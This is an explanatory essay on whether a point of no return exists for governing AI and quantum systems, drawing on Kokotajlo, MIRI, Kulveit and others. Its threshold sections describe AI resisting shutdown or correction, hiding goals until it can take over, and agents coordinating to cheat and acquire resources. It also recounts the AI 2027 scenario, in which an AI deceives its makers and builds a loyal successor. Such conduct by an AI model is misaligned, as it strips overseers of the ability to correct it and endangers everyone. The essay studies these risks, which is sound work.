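# Whether a point of no return exists for governing advanced AI and quantum systems

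## What a point of no return in governance would be

A point of no return is the last moment at which a given actor, with given means, could still secure a given outcome. The phrase comes from aviation, where it marks the place on a route beyond which an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to the airfield it left. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology use it to describe the worry that, after some moment, no government or other institution will be able to regulate the technology. Some researchers expect such a moment. Others think that control is lost gradually, with no single threshold, or that nobody has shown that such a point exists. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people define the point using different actors, means and outcomes.

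*Governance* means the ability of governments and other institutions to set rules for a technology and have them obeyed, including the ability to stop or reverse its use. Losing that ability is different from using it badly. A parliament that could ban a product and declines to may be making a mistake, but it can correct the mistake next year. A parliament that bans the product and finds that nobody complies has lost governance. So has one whose ban everybody at home obeys while the same product does the same damage from abroad. It also matters whose ability is in question. If a small ruling group used AI to make itself immovable, that group would govern AI very thoroughly, and everyone else would have lost the ability to. (None of this has to end in catastrophe. People might lose all say over a technology that then does little harm.)

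A trained AI model consists of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Producing the weights, called *training*, takes many chips, while running the finished model, called *inference*, takes few. Regulators would therefore have a small number of large sites to watch under a rule about training, but a rule about inference may have to cover anyone with a copy. Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which, unlike the bits of an ordinary computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured. A machine with enough reliable qubits could break the public-key encryption now in wide use, so with quantum systems, people mostly fear permanently losing the secrecy of data.

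### Kokotajlo's definition and the falling ball

For AI, the usual starting point is *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), a short essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It defines the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day might come years before any AI system holds political power, for example because rivals are about to build the same dangerous system or because too much money already depends on it. The definition had a practical purpose, because people were planning careers around forecasts of when AI would take over. A career that becomes influential one year before the takeover is no use if the last chance to prevent it passed three years earlier. Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who says of existential risks in general that what matters is the time when somebody can still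 act. Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost gradually rather than in a day, and that the loss might already have begun.

When *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* later came up for the yearly review of older posts on the forum LessWrong, one reviewer objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. The reviewer's example was a falling ball. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, ignoring air resistance. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. A net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s fails after 5 seconds, and one that can absorb 98 kg·m/s fails after 10, by which time the ball has fallen 490 metres. The reviewer remarked that it would be odd to treat the point of no return as a fact that exists independently of the net and use it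 to work out how strong the net should be.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He granted that the essay might have given the impression that he was describing an objective fact, but pointed out that he had tied the idea to a "we", a group whose present influence could shrink drastically. The reviewer still objected that influence in the real world is so tangled that there is probably no identifiable point, and that the existence of one would be surprising and need explaining. The reviewer added that a pessimist should think most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI started and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count, and the point comes when most of the little that remains is gone.

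This convention is sensible for somebody planning a career, but it can hide a decline. Suppose that influence falls by a fifth every year. It will then take about ten years to fall to a tenth of today's level. The same was true in 2020 and will be true in 2036. People who update the baseline every year could therefore lose almost all their influence without ever recording that they had passed the threshold. Using the definition to track a decline requires a fixed starting level.

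Another participant in the thread questioned what "ability" means. The definition has to be restricted to actions the actor could actually find and carry out. Otherwise there would never be a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the source code of a perfectly safe AI, even though nobody knows what to type. People will disagree about which actions qualify.

### A formal version

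The repairs that came out of this exchange fit into one expression. Take an actor *A*, a set Π of policies that *A* can feasibly carry out, an outcome *O* that counts as acceptable, and a required probability β. The point of no return is then

*T* = the latest *t* for which some policy π in Π gives Pr(*O*, if *A* starts π at time *t*) ≥ β.

The point of no return is the latest start date at which some available policy still reaches the acceptable outcome with the required probability. For the ball, Π contains a single net, *O* is a caught ball, and *T* is 5 or 10 seconds. If the net takes 2 seconds to unroll, the latest times to start unrolling it are 3 and 8 seconds, respectively.

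Two people can use this definition correctly and get different dates if they have different actors in mind or different evidence for the probabilities. There is no such date if some policy would work however late the actor starts it. If no policy would work even if the actor started it today, either the date has passed or there never was one, because no policy would ever have worked.

The definition also helps with the reviewer's worry about gradual loss. Every choice of β still produces a date when the chance of success declines smoothly, but the dates lie much further apart than they would if there were a real threshold. For the ball and its net, the dates coincide exactly because the catch is certain before 5 seconds and impossible after. The time between the dates for a 95% and a 50% chance of success therefore measures how sharp a claimed point of no return is. Anyone who announces a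 single year should also give the probability used, because the year depends on it.

### The precedent in climate research

In *The point of no return for climate action*, climate researchers Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. They fitted a simplified model of carbon dioxide and temperature that included random variation to the results of a large set of full climate models. They then ran the simplified model many times for each possible start year and counted how often warming stayed below the limit.

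The moderate policy raises the share of energy from renewable sources by 2 percentage points a year from 14% in 2015, and the fast policy raises it by 5 points a year. The extreme policy ends fossil emissions overnight. Nobody proposes this, but it marks the limit of what is physically possible. The dates below don't account for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Warming limit and policy | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
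|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 2 °C, fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 2 °C, extreme | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |
| 1.5 °C, moderate | 2022 | 2018 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 1.5 °C, fast | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 | 2016 |
| 1.5 °C, extreme | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 | 2022 |

For the 2 °C limit alone, the point of no return falls anywhere between 2022 and 2056. Moving from the moderate to the fast policy delays it by ten years. Accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in ten delays it by about nine. Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide late in the century would move the 2035 date to 2042. Stronger policies delay the date but don't narrow the range, since the 50% and 95% columns for the 2 °C limit are 18 years apart in every row.

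The target can still be met after the point of no return has passed. Under the moderate policy, starting in 2035 gives a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C, and starting in 2040, five years past that point, still gives 47%. For the 1.5 °C limit, a 2040 start gives 2%, which is closer to what most people mean by no return. Aengenheyster and colleagues present the choice of limit and probability as a matter for scientific and political debate, which seems right, since there is no physical reason to choose 67%.

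Nobody has a table like this for AI. The climate calculation uses a measurable outcome (temperature), a tested model of how emissions affect it, and a short list of policies. For AI, people disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, and no model estimates the probability of an outcome under a given policy in a way that most researchers would accept. Companies and states also react to being regulated, unlike carbon dioxide. Dates for a point of no return in AI governance are therefore much less certain than the climate dates, which already span decades.

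### Working backwards from a date

Lead times are the part of the calculation that carries over most easily. Suppose everybody knew that a dangerous AI capability would arrive in December 2028 and that a rule in force by then would contain it. A law that takes 36 months from first draft to enforcement would have to be started by December 2025. An emergency order that takes two months could wait until October 2028. Thirty-six months is realistic for a major statute. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations notes in *The closing window for AI governance*.

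In December 2026, the government in this example is a year past the point of no return for the law but has 22 months left before the one for the order. It can also combine the two measures. If the order can stay in force for twelve months, the law does not have to be ready until December 2029, so the last date for starting it moves from December 2025 to December 2026.

It would be wrong to conclude that fast instruments remove the problem. If courts strike down four emergency orders in ten, an order has a 60% chance of working, and for a government that requires 90% it does not count as a policy at all, however early it comes. The date for such a government falls back to that of the slower and more reliable law. Uncertainty about the arrival date pulls in the same direction. Say there is one chance in ten that the capability arrives before December 2027. To be 90% sure of being in time, the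 government must have its rule in force by that month, which means starting a perfectly reliable order by October 2027 or the law by December 2024. (Mosca's inequality, a rule of thumb for when to replace encryption that quantum computers could break, rests on similar arithmetic.)

### Hard, soft and merely expensive

In *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of point of no return. At a *hard* one, people can no longer switch the AI systems off because the systems are capable enough to prevent it. At a *soft* one, the systems could still be switched off, but no longer will be, because people depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point gets too little attention, is about as hard to come back from as the hard one, and will probably come first.

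A commenter replied that political will comes and goes, so a lack of it need not be permanent. Governments may have no wish to stop AI this year and a strong wish in three years, for example after mass unemployment or because the leader of a great power has become frightened. Alfour conceded that the essay had put this badly. In the corrected version, the soft point is reached when institutions are so captive that no independent will to govern is left, not merely when nobody happens to want regulation. This answers the objection but makes the claim much harder to establish, because it requires evidence that governments' reluctance could not end, whatever happened to voters, leaders or the economy, and not just that they are reluctant today.

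The same discussion includes a small real case. OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. But OpenAI had been able to switch the model off and remained free to do it again. At most, the case shows, on the scale of one product, the kind of pressure that would produce a soft point of no return.

Under the formal definition, a hard point is reached when shutting the systems down is no longer in Π for any actor. Whether a soft point has been reached depends on who the actor is. It is odd to say that a government has lost the ability to do something it could do tomorrow if it chose. It makes more sense to say this of campaigners outside the government, because its refusal is an external constraint on them, and once that refusal is permanent they have lost their chance to get the systems shut down. Kokotajlo's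 "we" were people in this position. Some of the disagreement over soft points is between readers who take the government's point of view and readers who take the campaigners'.

Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation irreversible when restoring the cause to its earlier state does not restore the effect. This covers two situations. In the first, reversal is strictly impossible, as when a patient dies, or impossible for all practical purposes, as when somebody burns a letter. In the second, the effect can be undone, but only by some means other than restoring the original cause. Both occur in governing advanced AI and quantum systems. Once a foreign service has read a secret, improving encryption will not make it unread. If a government permits the publication of a model's weights and then withdraws permission, the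 downloaded copies remain, and getting them back, if anyone can, takes a separate effort.

Dependence on AI is different from either. If a country's hospitals and payment systems run on AI, switching it off would do great harm, but it would end the dependence, so the reversal should not be called impossible. Analysts have to choose how much harm a policy can do and still count as feasible, and that choice can move the date a long way. Cutting the power to every large data centre, for example, would stop most advanced AI for a while. An analyst who keeps that option in Π will put the point of no return later than one who rules it out, even if they agree about everything that will happen.

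### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to govern a technology can close off options, but it also gives people time to learn the technology's effects, which makes it hard to decide when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem as a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched in the economy and daily life that changing course is slow and expensive.

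In a single analysis, the Centre for Future Generations calls for immediate action because the opportunity to set rules for AI is shrinking, but also warns that the AI Act may have come too soon and may commit European institutions to a course that does not fit how AI develops. The second concern is an example of *path dependence*, in which early choices constrain later ones. Here, the regulation itself is the constraint. The think tank bases its judgement that the opportunity is shrinking on ten scenarios and on trends in the field. It has not measured anything comparable to the climate dates.

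The dilemma can leave a government with no suitable time to act, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose its chance of choosing the right rule rises from 30% this year to 60% next year and 90% the year after, as it learns more, while the chance that a well-chosen rule can still take hold falls from 90% to 60% to 30%. Multiplying these gives overall chances of success of 27%, 36% and 27%, so the middle year is the best time to act. But if the government requires at least a 50% chance, none of the three years is suitable, and it cannot be said to have missed its chance to act.

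For a government content with 30%, the answer depends on whether the point of no return is defined by the first start year that fails or the last one that succeeds. Aengenheyster and colleagues use the first year that fails. In their model the two definitions are equivalent, because delay only ever makes things worse. In the toy case, a start this year would fail but a start next year would succeed, which is why the point is defined by the *latest* date that works.

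Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later. In the toy case, a government that could pass a rule this year and revise it in each of the next two would get the benefit of acting early without having to get the rule right the first time. This helps less with AI if the rules are hard to change once they are in force, and the Centre for Future Generations expects the AI Act to be difficult to amend.

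## The view that a decisive threshold lies ahead

Most people who expect a decisive threshold expect it to come with *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Until then, they think, people can correct their mistakes in governing AI. Afterwards, a machine could stop them from correcting anything. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to exceed people in planning, hacking, persuasion and scientific research.
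2. Developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend.
3. A system with other goals gains by preventing people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. Once such a system has a large enough lead, people cannot win it back.

If all four are true and somebody builds such a system, people lose the ability to stop or reverse the use of AI, and governance ends even if nobody dies. Many supporters add a further step, from loss of control to human extinction, and most of the probabilities they publish are for extinction. Since extinction would also end governance, their probability of losing governance must be at least as high.

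### The case for each premise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. *The Problem*, which sets out its current position, argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days, without seeing any human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example applies only partly to a skill like persuasion. But AI may not need to be better than humans at everything. Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) argues that four types of skill would be enough to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them as hacking, persuasion,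 concealing thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between AI agents. Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for capabilities very close to these.

The premise about goals rests on how developers make AI. They design a learning procedure that produces a network whose workings they mostly don't understand. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, which is choosing the right goal, from *inner alignment*, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favored only reproductive success, yet it produced people who like sugar, a taste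 that helped them reproduce until they invented junk food.

In MIRI's view, testing doesn't solve this because a system with the wrong goals can behave well for as long as that is useful to it. Watching someone use power in a board game tells you little about what they would do with real power. Developers can only test a system safely while it has no real chance of taking over, and the failure that matters would appear once it does, so they would have to succeed the first time a system has that chance.

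MIRI explains why a system would resist correction by comparing it to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it dislikes them. Likewise, a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill is less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off or gives it a new goal. A capable system would therefore have reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct. The argument applies only to systems that keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. MIRI expects superintelligence to be like that because long, difficult tasks require such persistence.

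The premise about the lead depends mainly on speed. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. People would then be like an 11th-century army facing a 21st-century one. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow this down. The effect could be large, depending on how much of the work consists of physical tests that nobody can speed up. If such tests make up 1% of the work, the overall speed-up falls from 10,000 to about 99, or roughly two years of progress a week. If they make up 10%, it is only about ten. MIRI argues that a fast thinker would plan carefully to need few tests, as designers of space probes do, and would favour very small machines or microbes because experiments with them run quickly.

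### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state, a company with an obedient AI, or the AI itself could hold it. Bostrom argued that whether the leading project gains such an advantage depends on how its head start compares with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A project that is a few months ahead can complete a takeoff lasting days before its rivals begin theirs, but a takeoff lasting decades gives others time to catch up.

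A project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. Even a large lead does not force anyone to use it. The United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did, and did not use that lead to take over the world. Supporters of the threshold view would reply that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no comparable reason to hold back.

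MIRI also expects a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage very quickly, but over all of humanity, including whoever built it. MIRI therefore thinks it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. It describes the point of no return as the moment when somebody achieves superintelligence. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

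### Last chances before the takeover

MIRI places the point of no return at the date of an event, but the last chance to act usefully can come much earlier. Kokotajlo describes three scenarios in which this happens.

In one scenario, a company has built a superhuman agent and kept it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The only thing anyone could use against their systems would be another unaligned system. If the others will deploy theirs eight months after the first company finishes, and persuading them not to takes a year, then the persuasion had to start at least four months before the first system existed.

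Another scenario needs no superhuman system at the start. Weaker AI spreads through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than safety methods, and so much money depends on the technology that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Amodei describes much the same trap in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain at all. The scenario is close to Alfour's soft point of no return, although Kokotajlo's version still ends with AI that nobody can control. The point can pass without any single dramatic event, because the mistake people would regret is failing to do the safety research or build a political movement while opposition was weaker.

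In the last scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion, but that is enough to ruin public reasoning. Politics becomes so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously, because factions with more money and data dominate their attention. Kokotajlo adds that the people trying to reduce the risk might also become worse at finding the truth. The events of autumn 2026 count against the idea that this has already happened. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, his post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The warnings clearly reached the public, though the attention they received doesn't show that people judged them soundly.

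*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, places a last chance to keep control of advanced AI in October 2027. By then a fictional American company relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working towards goals of its own, somebody leaks this to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is close behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, it builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving its makers, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read.

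The last chance comes more than two years before the takeover, as Kokotajlo's earlier essay would suggest, and very few people are in a position to take it. A parliament that needed a year to pass a law would have had to start by October 2026, a year before the committee met. The branch point is not evidence that such a moment will come, because the authors chose where to put it. But it does show that they think such a moment would require somebody to have noticed the problem while the people in charge can still switch the system off.

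### Who holds the view in late 2026

Coxon's resignation drew support from inside Anthropic. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes a three-part plan and says Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei warned that a more capable version of the group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer might take over the internet within six to twelve months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slowdown, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

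Amodei's position differs from MIRI's. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. But few people who ask for action believe this, and MIRI doesn't either. MIRI claims that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would be fatal, and that governments can still prevent this.

Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says the figure isn't meant to be precise. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that the main disputes won't be settled before it is too late to change course. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).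 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

These estimates are hard to compare because they are for different events over different periods. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10–20%, says that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Still, small disagreements about the premises can produce large ones about the conclusion. If extinction required only the four premises, and each had the same chance of being true given the ones before it, an overall chance of 10% would need about 56% for each premise, 50% would need 84%, and 90% would need 97%. Somebody who finds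 every premise only slightly more likely than not would therefore end up near Hubinger's lower bound.

People can also support precautions without finding the argument convincing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was unsure how worried to be when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

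### What they ask for

The proposals range from slowing AI development to banning superintelligence. Patel reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Irving wants to pause AI development now. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

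MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" first. They would track the relevant hardware, allow advanced AI work only at a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI then wants a worldwide halt until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built without destroying humanity. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* (2025) strongly favours building an off switch but partly disagrees with a long halt. Under the definition used here, an off switch delays the point of no return even if nobody ever uses it, because it adds to the policies that governments can carry out.

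In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called for indefinite hard limits on the total computation used to train a neural network and on how fast it runs. He suggested that the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI might lie near 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly what it took to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies have since trained much larger models and governments have not lost the ability to act, so that number did not mark a point of no return. A limit could still work as a precaution, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as more efficient algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

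Aguirre made broader demands in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences that require companies to guarantee their systems are safe and controllable, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI. Companies that fail basic safety requirements would lose access to national markets. The same week, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that people must keep control of AI, while US President Donald Trump opposed governing it through any international arrangement.

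### Which premises the critics reject

Aguirre names two critics, Gary Marcus and François Chollet, who argue that enlarging today's systems will not be enough to produce superhuman AI. He points out that their argument does not rule out combining those systems with other techniques. If they are right, the threshold comes later or by another route, but the premise could still be true.

The premise about goals attracts more fundamental objections. Most of them respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, complain that it offers almost no empirical evidence for such a drastic conclusion. A defender can answer that nobody can observe a superintelligence before one exists, and that an argument from how training works still carries weight. That is fair, but it doesn't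 justify the 97% figure. A claim about what training usually produces should be partly testable on existing systems.

A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that mistakes become fatal once AI can take over, but doubts that this alone would make safety methods that worked in earlier tests stop working. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so MIRI has to identify what about the new situation would break the methods. MIRI answers that a system with a real opportunity to take over has, for the first time, a reason to stop behaving well. That is a serious answer if the system has been hiding other goals all along, but a system that got roughly the intended goals from training would have nothing to hide.

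Chatbots don't seem to pursue anything persistently, which makes resistance to correction look less likely. MIRI replies that such chatbots were also bad at long tasks, and that the two traits go together. If so, AI agents, which can now do much longer tasks, should pursue goals more persistently. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to incidents that summer in which groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

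An objection from economics is that a superintelligence might keep people around after the takeover, since by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that the law fails when overpowering the partner yields more than trade, and that people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars. This dispute hardly matters for governance, because a superintelligence that kept people as trading partners could still refuse to let them switch it off.

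### If progress is gradual

The premise about the lead is easiest to accept if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks. *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, traces most of the book's story to online writing from 2005 to 2008. In that writing, a sudden takeoff also distorts whatever values people try to program into the AI. Gradual progress would weaken the premise about goals, because developers could learn from failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm. It is less clear whether gradual progress would also prevent the threshold.

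Suppose the chance that people can still shut a system down is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the system's capability divided by that of the people and tools opposing it. Real capability isn't a single number, but this simplification doesn't affect the argument. The chance is 95% when *r* is 1/19 and falls to 50% when *r* reaches 1, a little over four doublings later. That fall takes about four months if *r* doubles every month and more than four years if it doubles every year. Slower progress makes the point of no return less sharp and gives people longer to act, but *r* still passes 1. To prevent that, the people and tools opposing these systems have to improve as fast as the systems do, which probably means using AI that people can trust.

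Christiano long expected AI to take off relatively gradually and developers to make it safe. But by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### If there are several rival systems

When several AI systems are about equally capable, none has a decisive strategic advantage over the others, but people can still lose to all of them together. If none of the systems has the intended goals, their rivalry may delay one system's victory without giving people any way to regain control. Governments might also keep control of their own AI but fail to protect their citizens from other AI systems. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) describes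 uncontrolled systems producing pollution and war on an unprecedented scale, and argues that this too could end in extinction.

Whether having more systems is safer depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose there are ten systems, each with an independent 90% chance of staying under control. The chance of avoiding disaster is only 35% if one uncontrolled system can do irreversible damage, but almost 100% if one controlled system can contain all the rest. However, the systems are unlikely to be independent, because their developers use similar training methods. If they share a flaw, so that either all ten stay under control or none does, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% whether attack or defence is easier, the same as with one system.

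## The view that control is lost gradually

People who expect a gradual loss of control think humanity could lose the ability to govern AI, along with much else, even if every AI system did what its owner asked and nobody tried to seize power. The argument for a decisive threshold, by contrast, depends on a machine with goals its developers did not intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the gradual view. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they cannot run without them, and that AI could end that need in all three at once.

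### Why institutions serve people

People keep institutions working in their interest partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. An institution that runs on human work and money has to keep the people who supply them alive, reasonably healthy and more or less willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

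For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, workers may have no tasks left to move to. Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

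States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by a quarter of all workers costs it 20% of that revenue, but if they supply 8%, the same strike costs it 2%. Automation would also weaken an older safeguard, the ability of police and soldiers to refuse orders.

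The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so outside income does not by itself end popular control. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, companies and army. There is no precedent for a state that needs its people for almost nothing.

The argument about culture has the least evidence. Ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and consume much of what circulates, a harmful ideology could outlive the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now reproduce the persona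 after a few lines of prompting. The pattern spread partly through machines, but people posted the conversations, the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

### Why people might not stop it

Competition pushes companies and states to hand more decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts may fall behind one that relies on AI. Expectations can also make automation harder to reverse, because if students avoid a profession they expect AI to take over, fewer people will be able to do the work later.

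Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can just move the problem. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less and less on them. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more control over what people read and hear.

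This is also the basis for the claim that the loss of control is irreversible. Governments and economies that badly failed people have tended to collapse because they depended on people to run them. Without that dependence, a bad arrangement could last. Under the formal definition, the set of feasible policies shrinks gradually rather than emptying on a particular day. Strikes, boycotts, tax refusal and mutiny each become a little less effective every year, so the last date for a 95% chance of success may come decades before the last date for a 50% chance.

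Living standards could rise while people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either kind could end governance, though only absolute disempowerment threatens survival.

Some people who hold this view are as worried as anyone who expects a sudden takeover. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, on top of the risk from other causes. Kulveit and colleagues give no such estimate. They think people can still intervene, although nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. They also list the search for tipping points among the open research questions.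 Their argument is therefore compatible with a threshold but doesn't depend on one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the social feedback that slows the process. People organise, form parties and turn against technologies, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Serious conflict over AI might therefore break out well before AI could displace anyone from power, and it could reverse the trend.

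Jedlička is right that a steady decline without much resistance would be historically unusual. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that the usual remedies backfire. They haven't shown that this always happens, nor has Jedlička shown that resistance would succeed. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, resistance works best early, because a strike is most effective while employers still need the strikers. The public reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is some evidence that people will object while they still have influence.

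### Accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe scenarios in which institutions keep working smoothly without people. Institutions could also break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a *decisive* path to catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt event, with an *accumulative* path, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

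Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become entry points for criminals, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

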